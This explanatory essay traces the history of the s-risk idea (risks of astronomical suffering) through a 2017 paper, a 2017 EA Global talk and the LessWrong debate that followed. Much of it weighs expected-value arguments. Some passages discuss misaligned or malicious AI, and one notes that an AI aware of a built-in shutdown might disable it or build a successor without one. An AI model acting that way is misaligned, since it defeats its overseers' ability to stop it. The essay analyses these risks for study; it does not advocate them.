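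Competition could have the same effect even if nobody wanted it. Bostrom imagines a future in which most minds are "uploads", human minds copied into computers, and spend nearly all their time working. If anxious or unhappy uploads turned out to be more productive, firms that used them would drive out firms that didn't. The economist Robin Hanson expected uploads to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument works only if wellbeing and productivity happen to coincide. The two might coincide, since miserable workers often do poor work, but no one has been able to observe whether this holds in an economy of uploads.

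Sotala and Gloor also argue that random change is more likely to be bad than good for us, because a good life requires many things to go right and one serious problem can ruin it. Research on wellbeing suggests that, on average, people never fully recover from becoming disabled or losing a spouse, while the boost from getting married fades almost completely. But a study in the slums of Calcutta found that people were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. The authors note that life satisfaction is not the same as an absence of suffering, and leave a proper review of the evidence for another time.

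Their last scenario without a superintelligence is deliberate cruelty. Players of today's computer games kill thousands of computer-controlled characters. If future characters were sentient, a popular game could have far more victims than players. The evidence for the motive is fairly strong, since Romans watched gladiators die for entertainment and many people still want criminals to suffer. But it is pure conjecture that anyone could or would build sentient characters.

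Whether the chance of an s-risk is "comparable" to the chance of extinction depends on how likely two conditions are. An uncontrolled AI would have to run enormous numbers of complex programs, and those programs would have to suffer. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10% chance that such an AI kills everyone. If the two conditions have probabilities of 50% and 20%, the chance that it also causes an s-risk by this route is 1%, a tenth of the chance of extinction. If both are 90%, it is about 8%, which is comparable. Other routes would add to either figure. The paper gives reasons to take both conditions seriously, but none to prefer 90% to 20%.

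Sotala's claims were more cautious than the abstract's when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him six months after the paper came out, in *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018). He said some people at FRI felt that risks of extreme suffering might be even more probable than extinction, but that this "depends on a lot of assumptions".

### Superintelligence as a cure

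The "cure" in the 2017 paper's title depends on what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world. A singleton with good values could end the competition that forces firms to use unhappy uploads and forbid games with sentient victims. Sotala and Gloor concentrated on superintelligence because they thought other routes to a singleton, such as a world government or everyone gradually coming to share the same values, were unlikely in the near future.

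A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker in control of the future, also removes the safeguard of having many, because the outcome then depends almost entirely on its own values. Shulman had argued that if some groups deliberately use energy to create intense happiness and others to create intense suffering, even a slight majority of goodwill should leave more happiness than suffering. Sotala and Gloor note that this could fail if a singleton without compassion prevented anyone from creating the happiness.

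This is why the paper's first recommendation is ordinary AI alignment research, the effort to make AI pursue human values. Most people don't want astronomical suffering, so an AI that shared their values should try to prevent it. The recommendation fits awkwardly with the paper's warning that a slightly flawed utopia could contain much more suffering than a future ruled by an AI with completely alien goals. Alignment research reduces s-risks if it succeeds or its failures are mild, but it could increase them if it often produces near misses. The paper doesn't estimate which is more likely. It also recommends fallback goals and research into how suffering arises in brains and algorithms.

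### What became of the fail-safe idea

The fail-safe idea is still part of the institute's work, but the kind of AI that worries it most has changed. In 2016 it saw indifferent AI as the main danger. Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* says the group is mainly concerned with AI that creates suffering deliberately, out of traits such as spite, sadism or a desire to punish. If AIs do end up with the wrong goals, the agenda says, "we'd rather they be indifferent to us than actively malicious".

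The new agenda is about large language models, which didn't exist in their present form when Gloor wrote. Researchers look for "personas", groups of character traits that tend to occur together in a model, so that training one may bring out the others. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) say that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risk. Researchers can test this approach on existing models, which they can't do with backup goals for a hypothetical superintelligence. In *Plan B*, Stastny described early experiments at the institute in which extra training made deliberately misaligned language models fail less harmfully without making them fully safe.

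Researchers outside the institute have taken up the idea. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), updated in May 2025, includes a section on "backup plans for misaligned AI". It addresses the objection that anyone who can influence an AI's character might as well align it completely. Partial control could be possible where full control is not, because making an AI less spiteful may be fairly easy, while getting it to accept correction from humans may be very hard.

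Forethought's list conflicts with the 2016 report on one point. The list suggests that an AI with the wrong goals might be better if each additional resource mattered less to it than the last, because such an AI should be easier to bargain with. A paperclip protector is an extreme case of this, but Gloor wanted to avoid protectors because they could spend so much on simulations and other supporting work. He had already mentioned the bargaining advantage in his footnote about compromise. Neither paper settles which consideration matters more. That depends on whether powerful AIs would bargain with one another and whether their simulations would contain minds that suffer.

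## What did the 2017 talk mean by "the worst existential risks"?

Daniel called s-risks the worst existential risks because of how many individuals they would affect and how badly each would suffer. He did not mean that they are the most probable, and he warned against concluding that everyone should work on them first. To show that s-risks deserve attention at all, he relied on a separate and much less well supported claim, that they are "not much more unlikely" than human extinction caused by AI.

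### The date and the two versions

EA Global Boston took place on 2–4 June 2017 at Harvard University's Science Center. Labenz (2017) had announced in *Save the Date for EA Global Boston and San Francisco* that the conference would focus on "pushing the boundaries of effective altruism" and on how to think about speculative topics, so Daniel's subject suited it. The day he spoke is less clear, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of talks gives only the month. A French translation of the transcript, *Pourquoi les risques S sont les pires risques existentiels* (Daniel, 2017), dates the English forum post to 2 June. This is probably the date of the event, since the post includes the audience's questions and anyone is unlikely to have transcribed all of it on the first day of the conference. Later citations date the written version to 20 June. Daniel gave the talk again under the same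 title in Berlin that November.

The written version is based on Daniel's notes, so he may have skipped parts of it in Boston or added parts afterwards. The transcript is better evidence of what the audience heard, but it contains many mishearings, such as "negative sub-dynamics" where Daniel must have said "negative-sum dynamics". The French translator corrected some of these errors but translated that one literally.

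### Matt and Greta

Daniel opened with a story from the British television series *Black Mirror*. Greta is an upload, a human mind running on a small egg-shaped computer. Matt's job is to make uploads work as virtual assistants in their owners' homes, but Greta refuses. Matt speeds up time for her, so she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

If Greta spends six months alone while Matt waits five seconds, her mind is running about three million times faster than his. At that speed, she would live through more than 8,000 years in one of his days. The amount of suffering in a future with uploads therefore depends on how fast the minds run as well as how many there are.

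In the notes, Daniel says it is "virtually certain" that this exact story won't happen, and that it isn't an s-risk anyway. He uses it to argue that non-biological beings might be able to suffer, and that someone can cause severe suffering without wanting it for its own sake, since Matt only wants Greta to obey. To turn the story into an s-risk, he asks the audience to imagine a large population of uploads across the universe, each in solitary confinement for the rest of their lives.

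### Worst by definition

Daniel then showed a version of Bostrom's grid, which sorts risks by scope and severity. In this version, the scope of an existential risk is "pan-generational", meaning it affects everyone alive and all future generations. Its severity is at least "crushing", which Daniel explained as removing everything that would be valuable to them. Extinction is the main example of such a risk. He put s-risks beyond extinction on both axes because they could affect beings across the universe and would both remove what we value and add things we want to avoid, such as intense suffering.

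He told the audience that s-risks are the worst existential risks because "I just defined them" to have the worst possible scope and severity. The title's claim is therefore true by definition rather than a discovery about the future, since anything less bad wouldn't count as an s-risk.

Taken literally, "worst possible" is too strong. In the notes, Daniel also describes s-risks as "roughly as severe as factory farming", and a lifetime of torture could be worse than a battery hen's life. His definition requires only severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, so one s-risk could easily be a billion times worse than another. The title makes more sense as a claim about a category at the far end of both axes. The two versions describe that end differently. The notes refer to a threat to "all sentient life in the whole universe", whereas in Boston Daniel said "a significant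 part of the universe". The spoken wording fits his definition better, because suffering could exceed Earth's total many times over without reaching most of the universe.

The grid also leaves out everyone who isn't a victim, because scope and severity describe only the harm, not the rest of the future. A mostly happy future with an enormous number of people in agony therefore ranks as worse than extinction, even if someone would prefer that future to an empty universe.

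An audience member questioned whether the severity axis should extend past death, since some beings might prefer to exist even if their experiences were mostly negative. Daniel replied that there are usually practical reasons to respect such preferences, but that it is implausible that no amount of suffering could be worse than not existing. He asked people to choose between an hour of sleep and an hour of torture. Nearly everyone would choose sleep, which suggests that an hour of no experience can be better than an hour of terrible experience. This choice is weaker evidence about whole lives, because the sleeper wakes up afterwards.

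### An argument Daniel rejected

A listener who accepted the title might go on to reason as follows:

1. The best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks.
2. S-risks are the worst risks.
3. Therefore the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true by Daniel's definition, but he rejected the first. In the notes he called it false for people of nearly any values, though in Boston he said more mildly that it was "not clearly true". He added in the notes that he wasn't accusing anyone of having made this argument. But the title of his talk states the second premise, and an audience looking for the most good it can do might well assume the first.

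The argument leaves out how probable a risk is, how tractable it is (how much people can do about it) and how neglected it is. Suppose risk A would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a probability of one in 10,000, while risk B would cause only ten units but has a probability of one in ten. The expected harm is 0.1 units from A and one unit from B. Lowering risk B by 1% would therefore do ten times as much good as lowering risk A by 1%, even though A would be worse if it happened.

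Neglectedness can reverse this, so calling a risk "worst" doesn't show that working on it does the most good. If 1,000 people work on B and only ten on A, one more person might lower A by 1% but B by only 0.01%, and working on A would do ten times as much good.

Daniel set aside one reading of the first premise, in which a person's ethics include a special duty to prevent the worst outcomes. This duty appears in the transcript as a "maximum principle", probably a mishearing of "maximin", the rule that Bostrom had rejected. Daniel accepted that such a principle would give people additional reasons to focus on s-risks, but said it would still make no sense to work on them if their probability were zero or nobody could do anything about them.

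During the questions, though, Daniel gave an argument that partly revives the first premise. In many areas, he said, the worst outcomes account for most of the expected harm. For example, a few huge wars and epidemics cause a large share of all deaths from war and disease. So people who want to reduce expected suffering as much as possible should perhaps focus on the worst futures.

This works only if probability falls more slowly than harm rises. A future that is ten times worse but only five times less likely contributes twice as much expected suffering. If it is 20 times less likely, it contributes half as much. Researchers can check this pattern for wars and epidemics, which have happened many times, but not for s-risks, because no s-risk catastrophe has ever happened. Daniel called the idea only "somewhat plausible".

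### Too absurd to worry about?

Daniel began his discussion of probability by asking why anyone should worry about suffering on a cosmic scale when humans can't even get to Mars, an objection he had once felt himself. He replied that people often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and therefore underestimate the likelihood of events that have never happened.

This is a good reason not to trust the first reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is wrong. Most imagined unprecedented events never happen. The same habit of mind can also make people overestimate an event they can picture vividly, and Daniel had just shown his audience pictures of one. In an introduction published the same year, now on the Center for Reducing Suffering site, Tobias Baumann appeals instead to history, noting that new technologies have sometimes caused vast suffering when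 people didn't care enough about others. This at least gives a precedent for the general pattern, though on a much smaller scale.

According to Daniel, the two technologies most likely to make s-risks possible are artificial sentience and superintelligent AI. He said few philosophers of mind think artificial sentience is impossible in principle. Researchers had also drawn up a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in enough detail that a computer can do everything the brain does. Such minds would be easy to produce in huge numbers. A superintelligence could provide the other technology an s-risk needs, such as the means to colonize space.

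When asked why anyone should care about a mind made of silicon, Daniel described a thought experiment in which your neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. By the end you are a computer, but it is hard to identify a point at which other people should have stopped caring about you. This is a fairly strong argument for caring about faithful copies of human brains. It is much weaker for the programs in most AI scenarios, which would do useful work without copying a brain.

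Another questioner asked why a superintelligence would make minds that suffer rather than minds that feel nothing. Daniel pointed out that many AI systems learn by trial and error from signals about how well they are doing, and that pain serves a similar function in humans. People who can't feel pain struggle to avoid injury. He didn't think the learning systems of 2017 suffered much, but he worried that later ones might have the same design and be much more sentient.

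The comparison is imperfect because a low reward is not necessarily painful. In many settings, a system learns from the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every reward would not change its behaviour. The numbers therefore don't show where pleasure ends and pain begins. The system might feel only varying degrees of pleasure as it learns, or it might feel nothing.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

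In the notes, Daniel writes "This is not Pascal's wager!" and asks readers to remember this if they remember only one thing about the probability of s-risks. The passage is not in the transcript, so he either left it out of the Boston talk or wrote it afterwards.

In the 17th century, Blaise Pascal considered whether people should obey religious commands. One argument was that hell is so bad that people should try to avoid it even if they think God very probably doesn't exist. Concern about s-risks looks similar, since it also involves acting now to avoid a hell that people may think improbable.

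Daniel answers that Pascal's hell and worries about s-risks rest on different evidence. Pascal's hell comes from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and nobody can show that it is more probable than a competing hell. A rival religion might teach that people go to hell for following Pascal's. Worries about s-risks, by contrast, draw on "our best scientific theories" and general knowledge of the world, which people can use to estimate how probable various futures are.

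That deals with the arbitrariness of the wager, but many people also distrust Pascal's reasoning because an enormous stake can outweigh any probability, however small. If an s-risk would have 10^25 victims, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it amounts to ten trillion expected victims, about a hundred times the number of humans who have ever lived. To avoid this problem, Daniel needs the probability of an s-risk to be reasonably large. He concludes here only that this kind of reasoning "could in principle" show that the probability isn't negligible, so his reply depends on the comparison with AI extinction to show that it actually isn't.

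### Accident, conflict and evil intent

The second objection Daniel addressed was that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it might seem almost impossible unless somebody evil was trying to bring it about. He agreed that evil intent on this scale was very unlikely, but argued that there were two more plausible routes to that outcome.

The first is accident. People might create sentient programs that are more like animals than humans and have no way to tell anyone they are suffering. In the notes, Daniel calls them a "voiceless" first generation. His other example is the paperclip maximiser, with its sentient simulations and workers. "Accident" is a loose word for this example because, although the AI's builders would not have intended the suffering, the AI might know about it and have no reason to care.

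The other route is conflict. When agents compete for the same resources, each may do something harmful to get ahead, and all of them may end up worse off. Suppose two AIs both dislike suffering, but each can use a method that causes it. If neither uses it, each gets an outcome worth 5. If only one does, that AI gets 7 and the other gets 1. If both do, each gets 3. Each AI is better off using the method whatever the other does, so both use it and get 3 instead of 5. Daniel compared this with war, in which countries rarely fight for the sake of bloodshed.

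The conflict route is important to Daniel's case, but he discussed it only briefly. He had already spoken on the subject two months earlier at the Future of Humanity Institute, in a talk titled "Moral threats: the most plausible route to dystopia?", according to the Center on Long-Term Risk list.

Daniel used "evil intent" to mean wanting suffering for its own sake. Under that definition, a torturer who only wants a confession has no evil intent, and neither does Matt, although he hurts Greta on purpose. The claim that s-risks don't require evil intent therefore allows for a future full of deliberate cruelty, as long as the cruelty is a means to something else.

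In the notes, Daniel wrote that evil intent accounted for "only a tiny part" of what people should worry about. His colleagues later focused more on malevolence. At an s-risk workshop in November 2019, David Althaus gave a talk on reducing risks from malevolent, technologically enhanced humans, and by 2026 malicious AI was the institute's main concern. This shift doesn't show that Daniel was wrong about the probabilities.

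### Are s-risks nearly as likely as extinction from AI?

Daniel concluded from these routes that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. He gave no probability for either and didn't say how much less likely he thought s-risks were.

The two versions support the comparison differently. According to the notes, worrying about s-risks requires no new technology and no "qualitatively new feature" beyond what people concerned about AI already consider. In Boston, Daniel said that it took only a "few additional assumptions". The spoken version is more accurate, because an AI can fill the universe with suffering programs only if computer programs can suffer, and the risk of an AI killing everyone doesn't depend on that assumption.

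Even a few assumptions can make a large difference, as they do for Sotala and Gloor's similar claim about probability. Daniel said little to help listeners judge how likely his own assumptions were.

S-risks could also happen without extinction. Humans might survive and mistreat programs that can't speak for themselves, or go to war using AIs that they control. These possibilities add to the total probability of s-risks, so s-risks are not just a small subset of the futures in which AI kills everyone, but each possibility needs its own estimate. Daniel thought that some futures in which many groups control AI and neglect the suffering it causes might be closer in scope to factory farming than to the worst scenarios.

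The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide* is more cautious, describing the worst s-risks as seeming "much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. This doesn't strictly contradict Daniel, because it concerns only the worst s-risks and compares them with extinction from any cause. But it would probably surprise someone who had heard only the talk.

In the notes, Daniel makes a stronger challenge that is missing from the transcript. He writes that anyone who worries about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks has "the burden of proof". This would be reasonable if both worries required exactly the same assumptions, but worrying about s-risks usually requires more, and the person who adds assumptions should have to defend them.

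A doubter could also accept Daniel's estimate and still work on preventing extinction, perhaps because that seems easier than preventing s-risks. Daniel's own account of the flawed argument treats probability as only one of the things that matter. His case is stronger against people who take AI extinction seriously but dismiss s-risks as science fiction. They already believe that an indifferent superintelligence could take control of the future, so they need a reason to think it wouldn't create minds that suffer. In Boston, he concluded only that s-risks "warrant at least some attention".

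### A shutdown after 1,000 years

Daniel described reducing s-risks as "at least minimally tractable", since some existing work on AI safety and AI policy probably reduced them already. But the same work might help much more with s-risks than with extinction risks, or the reverse. His notes give the example of a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, because an AI that was going to kill everyone would probably have done so long before. But if the AI would otherwise have caused suffering at a steady rate for ten billion years, the shutdown would prevent all but one ten-millionth of it.

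Daniel called this a toy example, and it has obvious problems. An AI that knew about the shutdown would have a reason to disable it or to build a successor without one. The 1,000 years also might not be short for the victims, since minds running as fast as Greta's in the calculation above would live through about three billion years before the AI shut down.

In Boston he used a different toy example, closer to the fail-safe measures in Gloor's report. If people failed to control an AI, they might at least prevent it from creating extra sentient simulations or programs. He also mentioned policies that make a single dominant AI more likely than several competing ones, which would reduce the danger of conflict. But the outcome would then depend on one AI's values, a problem that Sotala and Gloor discussed later that year.

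Daniel also suggested less direct measures. International cooperation might prevent an AI arms race, and people who cared about a wider range of beings might treat artificial minds better. The second suggestion appears only in the transcript. He admitted that nobody yet understood very well how to reduce s-risks, and said that much of FRI's work was research into that question.

The notes contrast this work with building disaster shelters or preventing a deadly pandemic. Those efforts may make extinction less likely but, "to a first approximation", they don't change what happens if humanity survives. A footnote on the Center on Long-Term Risk's page for the 2016 essay goes further, warning that shelters might lead to worse futures.

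Even on the milder view, shelters can make an s-risk more likely. Suppose 1% of the futures where humanity survives contain an s-risk, and no other futures do. If shelters raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, the chance of an s-risk rises from 0.8% to 0.9%, even though surviving futures are no worse. Daniel didn't mention this. In Boston he left out the shelters and compared AI with asteroids and pandemics, which seemed much less likely to lead to anything worse than extinction. He told listeners new to s-risks that this was a reason to care more about AI relative to other existential risks, which many of them could do without changing what they worked on.

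Daniel also worried that s-risks might sound too weird to attract funding. He took hope from AI safety, which people had ridiculed ten years earlier as a fear of the Terminator. Since then, Bill Gates had endorsed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses paperclip maximisers and the mistreatment of simulated minds. This example shows that a strange-sounding cause can become respectable, but not how often that happens, since people rarely remember the ones that failed.

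Daniel's argument that s-risks were neglected was much the same as the one in the 2016 essay. Few people were looking for the projects that would reduce s-risks most, so anyone who did might find easy gains.

### The end of the talk and the 2019 edit

Daniel didn't expect to convince everyone. He compared people who want to improve the far future to passengers on a long drive, with a terrible thunderstorm at one end of the horizon and a beautiful summer day at the other. Some mostly want to avoid the storm, and others mostly want to reach the sunshine. None of them can see far along the roads, but they can talk, and he suggested they compare maps and handle their disagreements without wrecking the car. During the questions, he said he thought it fairly likely that people would never agree on the details of moral philosophy.

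The transcript ends the comparison with a warning about "an outcome that's worth for all", which must be a mishearing of "worse for all". The French version turns this into an outcome that is good for everyone.

In June 2019, the institute updated one passage of the written version, the long parenthesis about whether every s-risk is an existential risk. The transcript has nothing like it. The parenthesis also contains the only direct statement in either version that FRI is committed to suffering-focused ethics, and that many people instead find it plausible that a flourishing future matters more.

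In Boston, Daniel said that whether to prioritize s-risks depended partly on a person's ethical views, but he didn't describe the institute's own. An earlier form of the parenthesis may have been online in 2017, so the first readers of the notes may or may not have had this information. The opening definition also dates from after the talk. The rest of the page still uses the name Foundational Research Institute and gives Daniel's old email address at the institute, which suggests that nobody revised the page thoroughly.

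## How did the first readers respond?

Few people commented on the 2016 essay, but the 2017 talk started a long argument. When ignoranceprior linked to the essay on LessWrong in October 2016, the post got four comments. Kaj Sotala linked to the written version of Daniel's talk on 20 June 2017, and that post got about 106. Only two of the fifty highest-rated posts from that month have more comments. Most of the argument was about how much worse than extinction an s-risk would be, and whether trying to build a good AI could cause one.

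### Why the talk got more attention

A user called cousin_it called the talk the most important thing on the site in a long time. David Althaus asked whether cousin_it had missed the 2016 essay or whether the essay had failed to explain the idea. cousin_it replied that they had seen similar articles, "but somehow this was the first one that shook me".

Another user, casebash, offered some reasons. Earlier articles had discussed energy efficiency and used strange words such as "computronium" (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible). "S-risks" was also a catchy name for anyone who knew about x-risks, and the earlier essay's title didn't include it. That is true of the essay, but ignoranceprior had put "S-Risks" in the title of the LessWrong post, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

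casebash also complained that someone could read the essay's summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that the authors thought s-risks were much greater than x-risks. Lukas Gloor replied that he was confident of this only for people who care a great deal more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness. He and Althaus had therefore written a deliberately "balanced" essay that made no very strong claims. He still found it concerning that the essay hadn't got its point across. The talk's title did contain a strong claim, which may have helped, but the two posts also differed in other ways, including who posted them.

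The talk's style put some readers off. One reader complained about having to scroll so far for a definition and had lost interest by then, mainly because "generalizing from fiction is not useful". Brian Tomasik pointed out that the first sentence below the title slide described s-risks, in Daniel's words, as "risks of severe suffering in the far future", and asked whether that was insufficient. ignoranceprior recommended the 2016 essay instead, which had drawn four comments and was probably the better introduction for this reader.

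Daniel's comparison with factory farming also drew criticism. Someone quoted "s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming" and added "/facepalm". Tomasik explained that "severe" meant how bad things are for each individual, and that the rest of the sentence gave s-risks a larger scope. But Lumifer, another user, thought factory farming was an efficient way of producing food, so the comparison made s-risks sound trivial to them. Gloor guessed that more than half the population considers factory farming terrible. Lumifer doubted that most of those people knew much about it.

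### Had LessWrong known this all along?

The excitement puzzled a user called komponisto, who had thought s-risks were conventional wisdom on the site. One type of s-risk had even been the subject of an "infamous scandal" there, presumably the one over Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it.

Sotala instead recalled that people had assumed that if AI went wrong, everyone would probably just die. After the scandal, he said, they either refused to discuss the subject or complained about how the site had handled it. He had never seen anyone conclude that such outcomes needed separate investigation. Wei Dai, another longtime user, linked to discussions from 2012 onwards and asked whether cousin_it had already realized this back then. cousin_it replied that the argument now seemed much stronger, because pain is easier to produce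 than everything people value.

By the end, komponisto and Sotala mostly agreed. komponisto accepted that people on the site may not have taken for granted that preventing terrible outcomes could require its own strategies, and Sotala considered this idea one of the main contributions of Daniel's text. A comment on Tobias Baumann's FAQ that autumn supports both of them. The commenter recalled that in the late 1990s the Extropians, an early group of technological optimists, had discussed futures nobody would want to live in. But those discussions were mostly optimistic, and the commenter thought many of the worries were really about people's values changing.

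### A million times worse

cousin_it argued that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. If so, why shouldn't everyone focus on s-risks from now on? A user called Jiro thought this was a recipe for Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger can talk people into anything by describing high enough stakes, however improbable. cousin_it replied that one-in-a-million events aren't nearly that rare.

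Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, agreed that anyone who accepted the figure of a million should be mainly concerned with s-risks, but he didn't accept it himself. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction risks, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective.

Together, these guesses divide the value of work on s-risks by 1,000, so it does as much good as the same amount of work on extinction if an s-risk is 1,000 times worse. If an s-risk is a million times worse, work on s-risks does 1,000 times as much good, and if it is only 100 times worse, a tenth as much. Even if both of Christiano's guesses were too low by a factor of ten, the break-even point would be 100,000, so a million-to-one ratio would still favour s-risks. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether that ratio is right.

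Christiano and Daniel may have had different outcomes in mind, which could explain why Christiano's factor of 100 seems to conflict with Daniel's statement that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. Christiano was thinking of "optimized suffering", where someone designs minds to suffer as much as possible, and he thought that even a negative utilitarian should care only about that. Apart from causes nobody had thought of, conflict was the only scenario in the talk that seemed to him a plausible cause. Daniel's estimate also covered accidental suffering, which is easier to bring about but probably much less intense.

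A user called tristanm also found the probability claim poorly argued, and doubted even the conflict scenario, because a superintelligence that quickly took control would have no rivals to fight. Sotala replied that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees, yet have formed a civilization with many competing powers.

Christiano's factor of 10 applied only to known ways of reducing s-risks. He thought studying the subject and looking for new approaches was much more attractive, and probably worth some resources even for people who don't give suffering special weight.

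### Why an expected ratio can mislead

Christiano rejected the idea that s-risks are a million times worse than extinction, partly because of how people might calculate that figure. Someone might reason that if there is a 50% chance that s-risks are two million times worse than extinction, they are on average at least a million times worse. He considered this average ratio irrelevant and thought the comparison should divide the expected badness of an s-risk by the expected badness of extinction.

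Extinction is bad here because it prevents a good future. Christiano guessed that there was a better than 25% chance that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones. Suppose the chance is exactly 25%, and that otherwise the best possible future is only a millionth as good as the s-risk is bad. If the s-risk causes one unit of harm either way, the calculation is:

| | Pleasure matches pain (25%) | Pleasure is far weaker (75%) | Expected harm |
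|---|---|---|---|
| **S-risk** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Extinction** | 1 | 0.000001 | About 0.25 |
| **Ratio** | 1 | 1,000,000 | About 4 |

The average of the two ratios is about 750,000, but the s-risk's expected harm is only about four times that of extinction. Dividing each figure by Christiano's discount of 1,000 would give 750 to 1 in favour of work on s-risks using the first, but 250 to 1 in favour of work on extinction using the second.

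However, the second figure depends on treating the s-risk as equally bad in both cases. If the good future is instead worth one unit in both, the loss from extinction is always one unit and the s-risk's expected harm is about 750,000. Dividing the s-risk's expected harm by extinction's then gives the same answer as averaging the ratios.

Christiano linked to a post by Tomasik that was apparently about this problem. In Tomasik's example, on the website Reducing Suffering, someone must choose between helping two elephants and helping one human, but is unsure how to compare them. There is a 50% chance that all animals count equally and a 50% chance that an elephant counts for a quarter of a human because of its brain size. If the human's value is set to 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5, an average of 1.25, so helping the elephants is better. But if the two elephants' combined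 value is set to 1, the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so helping the human is better.

Which unit to use for s-risks depends on what people are unsure about. If they don't know how much happiness future technology could create, it makes sense to hold the suffering fixed, since the agony is the same either way. This supports Christiano's view. If they don't know how much agony matters morally compared with a good life, neither unit is obviously right, and the calculation can't settle the question.

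### Can pleasure be as intense as pain?

Christiano took the idea that good and bad experiences might be equally efficient from Shulman's blog post *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which Knutsson criticized. According to EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Shulman introduced the word "hedonium" for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and defined "dolorium" as its painful counterpart. Knutsson quotes him as expecting the two to be equally efficient "by symmetry".

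cousin_it saw several signs that they weren't. Creating one universe full of pleasure and another full of pain feels clearly bad, whereas under symmetry the two should cancel out. A life full of pain is also much easier to create today than a life that fulfils human values. Pain only requires a certain internal state, but people also care about things outside their own heads, such as whether their friends are real.

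Wei Dai answered that something can be hard to achieve without having a low maximum. The things people want beyond pleasure might be complicated to specify but require little extra matter or energy. If so, that complexity would make good futures rarer but not less valuable. cousin_it admitted having thought of the argument only the day before and being unsure of it.

Shulman joined the discussion with an evolutionary explanation for why pain seems stronger than pleasure. Animals look for shortcuts to pleasure, so they have evolved to find those shortcuts unrewarding. Delicious food becomes less pleasant when we are full, and populations with access to alcohol evolve resistance to it. No animal looks for ways to maximize its own pain, so there has been less selection for similar limits on pain. This explains why today's technology makes torture easy but not its opposite. Shulman thought that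 with fine control over a nervous system, engineers could create pleasures so strong that people would accept about one second of the worst pain for each second of pleasure.

He added that people already accept pain for the sake of love, money or children, and that mice cross electrified surfaces for tastier food. cousin_it doubted that humans would want to give the universe to minds built for such pleasures, whose decisions might look very inhuman. Shulman replied that someone with pain asymbolia, who feels pain but doesn't suffer from it, would still have reason to object to torture. Likewise, he argued, we can't conclude that some enormous pleasure has no value just because we have never felt it.

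This is a good reply to anyone who treats present experience as evidence about what is possible. It also explains away the intuition about the two universes. A user called dogiv independently explained it away too, by pointing out that extreme pain is familiar while our pleasures tend to be diffuse. But the even trade is a prediction about minds nobody has built. Christiano's version of the evolutionary argument was more modest. He argued that people focused on suffering sometimes dismiss the wish to go on living as a product of evolution, but evolution also produced our horror of intense pain, so the same reasoning would discredit both.

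Knutsson replied to Shulman's post two months later, in August 2017. He points out that equal efficiency would not imply equal intensity. A machine designed to maximize total pleasure might produce a vast number of mild pleasures, so pain could still reach intensities that pleasure can't. He also considers measuring pleasure and pain in "just noticeable differences", the smallest changes a person can detect. A machine could accumulate a huge number of these without seeming to suffer especially badly, which suggests the unit doesn't capture what matters morally.

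A 2022 article from the Center for Reducing Suffering suggests that if people are mainly driven to satisfy needs, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Intense suffering would then have no positive counterpart.

### The plain, the peak and the pit

cousin_it pictured the possible superintelligences as a landscape whose height represents how good the outcome is. Most of it is a flat plain of paperclip maximizers and other AIs that kill everyone without fuss. A tall, sharp peak represents an AI that achieves human values. Around the peak is a pit, astronomically deeper than the plain, which contains AIs that are almost right. The image is a vivid version of Gloor's worry about near misses. People who aim for the peak should compare it with the pit, cousin_it argued, and "if the pit is more likely, I'd rather have the plain".

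This conclusion can hold even if the pit is less likely than the peak. Suppose the plain is worth 0, the peak is worth 1 and the pit is worth −1,000. An attempt to reach the peak with a 20% chance of success is then better than settling for the plain only if the chance of falling into the pit is below 0.02%. But if the pit is only as deep as the peak is high, the attempt is worth making whenever success is more likely than falling into the pit. The conclusion therefore depends on the dispute about pleasure and pain.

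Althaus supported the image with the familiar argument that a very good future needs many things to go right, while a single failure can create a dystopia. He also noted that even a writer with little imagination can invent a convincing dystopia, though hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail. That may be better evidence about storytelling than about the future, since stories need conflict.

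Gloor agreed that the pit was extremely bad compared with anything that exists now, but he thought most of the suffering in it would be accidental and "comparatively unoptimized". He did not believe Shulman's point about energy efficiency, but he concluded that people who did should probably still prioritize extinction risks, because agents are more likely to optimize for good outcomes than for bad ones.

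Another reader thought a hell would be difficult to create, because designing the worst possible life requires almost as much knowledge of human values as designing the best. In this reader's view, AI researchers would have to get about 90% of the way to success and then turn sharply away from it. A user called Viliam replied that this was true only of maximizing suffering. Creating an astronomical amount of suffering, Viliam argued, only requires filling space with people living in bad conditions and stopping them from leaving. Viliam gave the example of an immortal Pol Pot with space travel.

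The user Lumifer objected to placing the pit (the worst outcomes) next to the peak (the best), arguing that if you want chocolate ice cream, a near miss is strawberry, not hot pepper extract. Good_Burning_Plastic replied that the two are close in *design*, because a single minus sign in a program separates an AI that maximizes a value from one that minimizes it. dogiv compared this to the difference between driving to a shop and driving into its wall.

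Lumifer then pointed out that cousin_it had exaggerated a familiar idea. LessWrong users often argued that losing a small part of human values could make the future unacceptable, which is much weaker than saying that losing any part creates a hell. cousin_it conceded this but thought that even a 1% chance of a hell might cancel out a hundred universes in which things went well.

### Yudkowsky's answer to the minus sign

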